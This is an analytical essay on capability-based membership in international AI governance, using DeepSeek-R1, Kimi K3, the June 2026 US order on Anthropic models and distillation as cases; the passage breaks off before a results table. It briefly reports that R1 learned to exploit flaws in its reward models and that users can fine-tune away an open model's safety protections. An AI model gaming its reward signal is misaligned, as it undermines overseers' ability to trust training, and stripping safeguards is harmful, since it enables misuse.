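# Capability-based membership in AI governance: the problems of spreading capability and entrenched members

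## What capability-based membership is, and the two objections to it

Capability-based membership is a rule that gives a seat or a vote in an international body to those who have a certain technical or economic capability. In AI governance, that capability is usually the power to build or control frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. The states or companies with this power would write the rules for frontier models, and everyone else would have to accept those rules or try to influence them from outside.

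Supporters find capability-based membership realistic, since an agreement on AI is worth little if the parties able to build the systems stay out of it. Critics often call it unfair. Two other objections are about whether the rule can work, fair or not. The first is that capability spreads, making it unclear who has it. The second is that a membership list fixed at one date tends to keep early holders in charge after others have caught up.

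### How AI bodies choose their members now

Most international bodies select members by criteria other than capability. Some require shared values. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, defines itself by human rights and the democratic values of its members. The African Union admits countries from one region, and United Nations bodies generally require only that a member be a sovereign state. Capability can change faster than these qualities. A country's region is fixed and it rarely loses its sovereignty, but it can gain or lose a place at the AI frontier within a couple of years.

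Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, counted how common each kind of entry rule is. They wrote in June 2026, when WAICO was still a Chinese proposal, and coded fifteen AI governance instruments, some of which are organisations and some only texts, by the gate each puts on entry. They list four gates in their method (values, capability, region, and open to all), but also use a fifth label, "club", in their results.

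| Entry rule | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Open to any state | WAICO as proposed; China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative; UNESCO's Recommendation on AI Ethics; the UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel |
| Shared values | Global Partnership on AI; International Network of AI Safety Institutes; G7 Hiroshima Process; Council of Europe AI Convention |
| Region | African Union AI strategy; ASEAN guide; EU AI Act |
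| Club | BRICS statement; Bletchley summit; Seoul summit |
| Capability | OECD AI Principles |

One instrument in fifteen has a capability gate, and even that label is doubtful. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich market economies, and Guey and colleagues don't explain the label. Elsewhere they group the OECD principles with texts that tie AI governance to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which sounds like a values gate. The capability they had in mind can hardly be the ability to build frontier AI, because most OECD members have no frontier developer. They also did not test whether a second coder would have assigned the same labels.

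The newest body, WAICO, instead lets any state join. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that eight more joined soon after and that most of the members have limited technological capability. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres stating the principle behind open membership at the launch: "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

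For states, then, capability-based membership is mostly a proposal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a treaty among the NATO states and China, and expects every state that could house frontier development to sign eventually. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start with only the United States and China on its governing council. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for an agreement on chips.

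Fifteen instruments are a small sample of a field with more than a hundred, and capability may still count informally. A summit host, for example, can invite technically important states without writing down a criterion. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant collaborations. A small working core can therefore exist inside a body that is formally open, but no rule establishes that core or defines when a state joins or leaves it.

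### The case for the rule

If only a few parties can build the most capable systems, an agreement restrains those systems only once each of them accepts it, however many others sign. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives another reason to start with the leading developers: dangerous abilities, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities, will probably appear first in models from the largest spenders on computing, so overseeing those few addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". Small groups also decide faster. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that some problems may be tractable only in narrow coalitions, whose members share values, have relevant AI capabilities or can move more quickly than a universal body.

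Speed may be harder to achieve than this suggests. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, also finds that clubs such as the G7 and the OECD can often move quickly, partly because their members are already somewhat aligned. A capability test does not select for alignment. Applied to frontier AI, it includes both the United States and China, and two rivals can block each other about as well as forty can. The rule does secure the presence of the parties whose consent is indispensable, so that part of the case for it still holds.

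### Five senses of "holding" a capability

All of this takes for granted that people know who the holders are. But "having" frontier AI can mean at least five things.

- Being able to train a frontier model. In training, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations over data and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. The amount of calculation is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that by April 2025 only two publicly available models had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
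- Possessing the weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. When a developer publishes the weights for download, the result is an open-weight model.
- Running the model at scale. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal ownership of a model from operational control, which depends on electricity, land, water, fibre and the skill to coordinate them. An owner without data centres can serve few users.
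- Using the model as a customer. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, which it can withdraw.
- Having legal power over the developer. States claim this over conduct on their territory, and also over their own nationals and companies abroad.

Physical location is a poor guide to the last of these, because a government can host a large AI data centre run by a company over which the US government has a legal claim. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and looked up who operates them. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, a rough proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. These figures are approximate because more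 than half the projects had no identifiable operator and Chinese facilities are probably under-reported. A legal claim over an operator also does not guarantee actual control.

In a dispute in June 2026, several of the senses no longer coincided. The US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models trained by the American AI company Anthropic (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers (Day, 2026, *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, while some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). By 27 June Anthropic had clearance to restore Mythos 5 to certain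 American organisations (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*). A few days later the White House cleared both models after a cyber review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

Throughout those weeks, Anthropic had the weights and the ability to train more such models. The US government had trained neither model but decided who could use them. Cisco was using a version of a model it didn't possess or control. A rule giving seats to "those with frontier capability" would admit Anthropic if capability meant having the weights and being able to train such models, and the United States if it meant controlling access. If it meant use, ENISA would have lost its seat in mid-June because of a decision made in Washington.

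### What the rule needs in order to work

Capability-based membership depends on three conditions. The holders of the capability must be identifiable, or nobody can draw up the list of members. They must also be able to control how the capability is used, because they were made members so that their agreement would settle what happens with the technology. Finally, membership must change as the holders change, or the body will end up with some members who no longer have the capability, while some who do have it will have no obligations to the body.

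Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to others, threatens the identification of holders and their power to bind. Pilz and colleagues give a simple model of one way it happens. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on training compute. Hardware turns money into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn operations into performance, so that

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

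Because both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Their example of the access effect is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, which many firms and governments could afford.

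The performance effect favours the leaders, who benefit from the same improvements as everyone else and spend more, so they usually reach each new level first. On this model, a capability spreads while the gap between leader and follower persists, unless performance hits a ceiling and followers narrow the gap. The model treats computing as the main determinant of capability and, in its basic form, gives everyone equal access to improvements. In reality, leaders keep some advances secret, and skilled researchers are scarce. Whether the holders can be identified depends on the level of capability, because few parties can build this year's best model but many more can match the best model of three years ago.

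Publishing a model's weights spreads capability faster and weakens the power to bind more. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer who releases weights cannot take them back and gives up control over their use. The June 2026 order could take effect as it did because Anthropic was able to switch off its models. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3, both released by Chinese companies, once others have copied the files.

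A defender of the rule can answer that capability should mean the ability to train models. Trainers remain few, and they decide whether the next model is published. This is a good answer for a body that governs future models, but it does little for one that wants to govern the use of models already in circulation, since most of the people running those will have had no part in the negotiations.

Entrenchment occurs when early members keep their privileges after the facts that justified them have changed. Changing the membership list usually requires the consent of existing members, who have a self-interested reason to refuse, since each new member dilutes their votes and any member removed might be them. The best-known case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which still defines a nuclear-weapon state by a cut-off date in 1967. Pilz and colleagues describe a commercial counterpart, in which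 early leaders keep their position through network effects and economies of scale even after losing their lead in performance. When members of a governing body become entrenched, the states left outside have a reason to set up a rival. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as such a rival, although it was a response to membership criteria based on values, not capability.

Admitting every party that catches up would address entrenchment, but as capability spreads, the body would keep growing and lose the small membership that was a main reason for using a capability test. How quickly it grows depends on the kind of test.

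### Absolute and relative criteria

An absolute criterion admits any party that reaches a fixed level of capability. A relative criterion admits parties within a set distance of the current frontier, for instance "within six months of the leader". Laws already use absolute criteria in the form of compute thresholds, which are fixed amounts of training compute. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as one test for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used 10²⁶ FLOP for what it called controlled models.

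Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They projected that the world's total AI computing would grow roughly 4.1-fold a year, assigned 30 to 40% of it to training publicly released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median results were as follows.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total to date | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total to date | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
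|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The table exaggerates the contrast because only its absolute columns are running totals. The contrast is still large on an annual basis. By the medians, about 48 new models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, against 15 near the frontier. The ranges are wide, with 90% intervals of 103 to 306 for the 2028 total and 7 to 35 for the relative count. The table also counts models, whereas a membership list would contain developers or states, which are fewer because one company can release several models a year. The absolute count grows while the relative count stays roughly the same, and that difference probably carries over to developers.

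Compute thresholds understate how quickly membership would grow under an absolute test of capability, meaning one set at a fixed level of performance. Algorithms improve, so 10²⁵ FLOP trains a better model each year, and a fixed compute threshold therefore corresponds to a slowly rising level of performance.

A relative criterion keeps the body small but causes constant turnover. Kumar and Manning report that the average size of training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. If the largest run grows at the same pace, a model that equals the leader today falls outside a factor-of-ten band in 17 to 20 months, and its developer loses its membership unless it trains something bigger. Someone would have to measure the gap continually and tell sitting members to leave. Those members would still have all the capabilities they had when they qualified.

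Which criterion fits better depends on the danger in question, a point Kumar and Manning make about regulation that applies equally to membership. If a model above some fixed level can help a person build a biological weapon, it can do so whether or not better models exist, so the absolute test tracks the risk. If the worry is a race among leaders, or abilities nobody has seen before, distance from the frontier is the better guide. A body concerned with both would need two lists, or would have to accept that a single list fits some cases badly.

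Anyone judging a particular body, in AI or an older field, needs the answers to four questions. What was the criterion, and in which sense did members have to "hold" the capability? Who measured it, and did they have a stake in the result? Who could change the membership list, and could existing members block the change? When the capability spread, did the body admit the newcomers, redefine the test to keep them out, or continue with only its old members while the newcomers went elsewhere?

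## Two open-weight releases from China: DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that roughly equalled the best released model of the American company OpenAI at mathematics and competitive programming. Eighteen months later Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best released models of Anthropic and OpenAI across a much wider range of work. Moonshot published K3's weights too. No international body existed to decide whether either company, or China, qualified for membership. Such a body would have had to deal with newcomers that caught up using inferior chips, and with capable models that anybody could download.

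### DeepSeek-V3 and what it cost

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), because its "mixture of experts" design sends each token through only some parts of the network. It therefore needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size.

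According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run took less than two months and covered 14.8 trillion tokens on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the United States restricted exports of the company's best chips in October 2022. To comply with the rules, Nvidia made the H800 exchange data with other chips more slowly, which can slow training because thousands of chips must constantly share results. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that the chips calculated while they waited for data. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the longer numbers developers usually use.

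The company later published R1's computing figures too, in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The table combines both sets of figures. R1-Zero was an experimental forerunner of R1.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
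| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

These are the costs of the final runs at an assumed rental price. DeepSeek states that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 figure excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model on a different chip, the A100. Neither covers salaries or the price of buying a cluster. Six million dollars is therefore much less than DeepSeek spent to become capable of this work. But a follower that reads the papers can skip some of the excluded research, so repeating the work would cost more than six million dollars and less than DeepSeek spent in total.

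All of these numbers come from DeepSeek. An official deciding in January 2025 whether the company counted as a frontier developer would have had little other information about its chips and spending. A test based on training compute would probably have excluded the company. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, V3's main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

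The mixture-of-experts design used in DeepSeek's V3 had been public for some time. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it through a Google translation system from 2020 and Mixtral, an open-weight model from January 2024. DeepSeek published a paper on its own version that same month. The analysis concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough, though it notes that this is easier to see in hindsight.

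### From V3 to R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek's researchers wanted to find out whether a model could learn this by trial and error, without worked solutions from people to copy. They took the base version of V3, before any final tuning, and applied reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

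For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program then compared each mathematical answer with the known solution, or ran each piece of code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for setting out the reasoning and answer in the required format. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then scored each answer against the others in its group:

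*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and the format reward is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers that of the rest, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. An older method trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how good each answer is likely to be. Comparing answers within a group makes that network unnecessary, which reduces the computing power needed for training and so helps a company short of chips.

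Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, went from scoring 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own working without being shown how. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

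1. They fine-tuned the V3 base model on thousands of readable worked solutions. Most of the raw material came from correct answers by R1-Zero, which human annotators and V3 rewrote in a more natural style.
2. They ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. They had the resulting model answer a large set of questions and kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 of them. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the V3 base model on the whole collection.
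4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning. For general requests it used reward models, which are networks that predict whether people will find an answer helpful and safe. The researchers used these only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more training the model learned to exploit their flaws.

R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a mathematics exam, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and had a slightly lower rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests (2,029 against 2,061). It trailed o1 by more on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and on a test of short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult. On 24 January 2025, R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, an independent site where users vote between two anonymous answers,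 after the site adjusted for the style of answers. R1 had therefore matched the best publicly available models in some kinds of reasoning but not in general knowledge.

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, the training method, and six smaller models trained on the same 800,000 examples. R1's MIT License lets anyone use, alter and sell the model with almost no conditions. Guo and colleagues warn that further training by users could remove a public model's safety protections. They rate R1's safety as moderate on its own and much better with DeepSeek's separate risk-control system, which anyone running a private copy can leave out.

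### What R1 showed about export controls

R1 is only limited evidence that export controls failed, though it is often cited as proof. The United States didn't ban sales of the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought its chips legally, and R1 tested only the first, weaker version of the rules. R1 also matched a model that already existed, so it didn't show that a company with 2,048 restricted chips could get ahead of one with many times more. The leading companies were free to use DeepSeek's more efficient methods on larger clusters.

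The release did show that controls of that kind couldn't keep the group of near-frontier developers small. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that technical commentators attributed the model's low cost to its architecture, its heavy use of reinforcement learning, and engineering ingenuity under the export controls. If they were right, scarcity encouraged some of the savings. When a membership list uses an absolute criterion, a developer only has to catch up to qualify.

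According to the cost table, the whole step from V3 to R1, including the experimental forerunner, took about 5% as much computing as V3. Because V3's weights were already public, another laboratory with 512 similar chips and the right idea could have attempted the same step on the same base model. Whoever downloads a strong base model gets most of the expensive work for free, so possessing a model and being able to build one are less separate than people often assume.

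### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3, and 104 billion of them are active for each token. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company admits that the model's overall performance trails the strongest proprietary models it tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that there is a "noticeable gap in user experience". The model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, compares the three models in detail.

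| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
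| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo rating) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |

The card gives scores for all three models on 32 tests of reasoning, coding and agent work. K3 came first on nine, second on 17 and third on six. These results deserve some suspicion because Moonshot was comparing its own model with others and ran many of the tests itself, often with different supporting software for each model. Some of K3's wins also overstate its lead. On 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, for example, Fable 5's safeguards passed the work to a weaker model, which probably lowered Fable 5's score. But the overall results agree with outside measurements. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57.1 on its combined index, fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

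R1 had been strikingly cheap to use, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that K3 was not priced as a discount substitute. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Those prices don't fit well with reports on K3, which often described it as strikingly cheap too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), for example, credits it with approaching American performance "at a fraction of the cost". K3 stood out from its American rivals because people could download its weights.

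On 23 October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that it is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, so Moonshot repeated on a larger scale what DeepSeek had done with V3. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. The index had changed since July, so the 55 is not a decline from K3's 57.1. No open-weight model had ever ranked so high against frontier models. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and by that date the download page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, was live.

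Other Chinese developers were also on the index. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists a model from the phone maker Xiaomi and a newer one from DeepSeek among those that K3.1 Pro overtook. A body that had admitted DeepSeek in 2025 and then closed its membership would have lacked the leading open-weight developer a year later.

### One maker and many possessors

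Moonshot trained K3, and China has legal power over Moonshot. If membership is a reward for building frontier models, Moonshot or China should get the seat whether or not the weights are published.

The seat was meant to make an agreement effective, however, and publishing a model's weights makes that much harder. Suppose that in August 2026, just after the release of K3's weights, a council of the leading developers and their governments had agreed to block a certain kind of request for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI could have complied within days by changing the software on their own servers. Moonshot could have done the same for customers who use K3 through its website. But the copies of K3 that other people had downloaded would have kept answering as before, because Moonshot can't update them and doesn't know where they all are.

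The council could regulate those copies only with the consent of whoever runs them, or of the governments in whose territory they run. They could run in any state with a data centre. The council would then have to admit nearly everyone or make rules for models whose weights its members had already released.

Moonshot has tried to keep some control over K3 through its licence, whereas DeepSeek attached almost no conditions to R1. Moonshot released an earlier model, K2, in July 2025 on terms similar to R1's, but required very large commercial users to display its name. The K3 licence is stricter, as Willison describes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Businesses that sell access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if they and their affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months.

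The separate agreement gives Moonshot some influence over the largest hosts. It could include safety conditions, and a governing body could ask for them. But the clause is about revenue. It doesn't cover a small host, a government laboratory or a company that runs K3 for its own staff, and a criminal group will ignore the licence. Even against a large host, Moonshot would have to sue in a court that accepts its claim, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directly.

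### Whether scarce computing power restores control

A defender of capability-based membership can reply that having a model's weights is not enough to have its capability. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than any ordinary computer can load into memory, and Moonshot recommends linked systems of 64 or more AI chips. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues that critics of open weights wrongly assume that downloading a model is enough to match its real-world effectiveness, without the computing power and tools to run it. If so, the holders of the capability are the owners of large data centres, who are far fewer and much easier to find than people with an internet connection.

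This is true of running the model at scale. Serving millions of customers or running tens of thousands of agents takes many chips, no matter who owns the weights. A body that wanted to control such uses could give seats to the main owners of computing power, or to the states with authority over them. Its membership would differ from a list of developers. American companies run much of the world's computing capacity, so the United States would have a strong claim to a seat as a holder of K3, even though no American company made the model.

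Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 chips because large linked systems can serve many users efficiently, but the model can run on far fewer. The model card also lists one type of Dell server as compatible. Its eight Nvidia B300 chips have more than two terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the weights. Memory is the main obstacle for a small user because all 2.8 trillion parameters must be loaded, even though each token uses only 104 billion. A mid-sized company, a university or almost any government could afford such a server, and others can rent one by the hour.

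On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Most charged the same price as Moonshot. If one provider turns a customer away, the customer can go to another.

Chip scarcity therefore helps more against some dangers than others. It gives a governing body some control over mass surveillance or very large fleets of agents, but does little to stop a small team that needs a few hundred good answers, for example to find weaknesses in a particular network or get past a difficult step in making a pathogen. The protection also weakens as hardware improves and developers fit the same ability into smaller models.

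### The American dispute of July and August 2026

K3 set off an argument in Washington within days. According to Axios, the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American ones. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two leading American developers shared a critical view of such models. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, and other critics said the resulting scrutiny could be regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

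Two days later a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), published an open letter against restrictions. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and the French developer Mistral. The list grew to more than two hundred, and the version on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI, but Anthropic didn't sign. OpenAI had apparently either changed sides or never been as hostile as the earlier report suggested.

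The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, let customers avoid dependence on one supplier, and give defenders the same tools as attackers. They also argue that closed models concentrate risk in a few places that can fail or be breached. But they concede the point that matters most for membership, which is that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

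Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses. He was more worried about an authoritarian government having stronger models than America's, whether or not their weights were public. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and never releases.

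Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale copying of American models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He thought an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn widely available materials into a biological weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

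Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from limits on free alternatives. There is little evidence of organised lobbying for an outright ban. Fortune (2026) questions whether the signatories' support for Chinese models is genuine and mentions that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a pro-Trump political group, but a donation doesn't show what the donor asked for. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* looked for the leaders of the anti-open side and found nobody who admitted to being one. Parts of the administration leaned towards restricting open models but didn't request a full ban.

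The two sides agree that nobody can recall published weights, but disagree about whether this is acceptable. Amodei's demand for tests before release follows from the point they agree on, because the period between training and publication is the last time a single party can decide what happens to the model. It is also the only time a small body of developers and their governments could have full control. Amodei accepts that tests would work only if they were global and included China. This is a fairly good argument for a body with few members, as long as each of them can actually stop a release.

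### What Beijing can stop

China's government has so far treated these releases as achievements. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promoted K3 on the city's website before the weights were out. But China regulates AI services strictly at home. Since August 2023, national rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to follow content restrictions, and many must also pass a security assessment. The rules don't cover a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it abroad, so Chinese developers can give away a model overseas while the state supervises its use inside the country.

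At least one developer now exercises some control before publication. *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Such a limit protects against casual misuse and may make serious misuse harder. But Guo and colleagues warned about this type of protection in R1's case, since a user with the weights can train the model further and may be able to restore what the developer removed.

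The Chinese government has reasons to let the releases continue. Open models win users and developers abroad, and the foreign companies that host them supply chips that Chinese companies lack. Open models probably also became more attractive to other countries after the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, because no government can switch off an open model. The reasons to stop the releases get stronger as Chinese models improve. A company that publishes a model near the frontier gives up revenue and gives rival states whatever military or intelligence value the model has. Criminals can also use the model to attack Chinese targets.

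If the Chinese government decides that open releases no longer serve its interests, it can act quickly. Moonshot's staff and offices are in China, and if the government ordered it not to publish its next model, Moonshot would be left selling access from its own servers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. China could then promise other members how its best model will behave and keep that promise, which would make it a capability holder in the full sense. Whatever its membership rules, a capability-based body's ability to bind the makers of the best Chinese models therefore depends on Beijing's policy on open releases, which Beijing can reverse in either direction.

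No such order would reach the models already released. China could tell Moonshot to take down the download page, and other governments could forbid their own cloud companies to host K3. These steps would reduce ordinary commercial use, but they would not delete the private copies, which are held in many countries under different legal systems. A state that wanted an independent AI supply would have good reason to keep one.

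Those copies would gradually fall behind the frontier, so their owners would soon stop counting as holders under a relative criterion, but they would count permanently under an absolute one. They could also improve their copies. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with a small fraction of the computing used to train V3, and anyone with enough chips can try the same on K3.1 Pro, with or without Moonshot's help.

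## Distillation: copying a model's abilities through its answers

A developer can copy much of what a model does without its weights, using only the model's answers, which customers can buy. In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Chinese companies have distilled models openly, with permission, and American companies accuse them of also doing it secretly and on a very large scale. If the accusations are true, some companies near the frontier may owe part of their position to the models they are trying to match, and it becomes less clear what capability a membership test should measure.

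### From teacher to student

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes distillation as prompting one AI model for outputs that can be used to train another. Distillation usually takes four steps.

1. The developer collects prompts that exercise the abilities it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably writing out its working.
3. The developer discards bad answers. It can check a mathematical result against the known solution, or run a piece of code.
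4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

In the last step, training adjusts the student's weights θ to make the teacher's answer more probable. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, and so on, it reduces the quantity

*L*(θ) = − Σₜ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Each term is large when the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's next token. The term is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. Developers fine-tune models on text written by people in the same way.

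Distillation takes little compute because the student is trained on complete solutions from the start and can learn something from every token. R1-Zero, which had no teacher, learned little more from each attempt than whether the result was right.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore separates authorised from adversarial distillation. The training can be identical in both cases, but in authorised distillation the owner of the original model has agreed to it.

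### The six models DeepSeek distilled from R1

DeepSeek's six small models are a good example of permitted distillation, because the company owned the teacher model and published the results. The students were open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta. DeepSeek fine-tuned each on the 804,745 examples it had assembled for R1, about three quarters of them mathematics and code. It made two or three passes over the examples and used no reinforcement learning on the students.

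The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1*. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 that doesn't reason at length before answering, is there for comparison.

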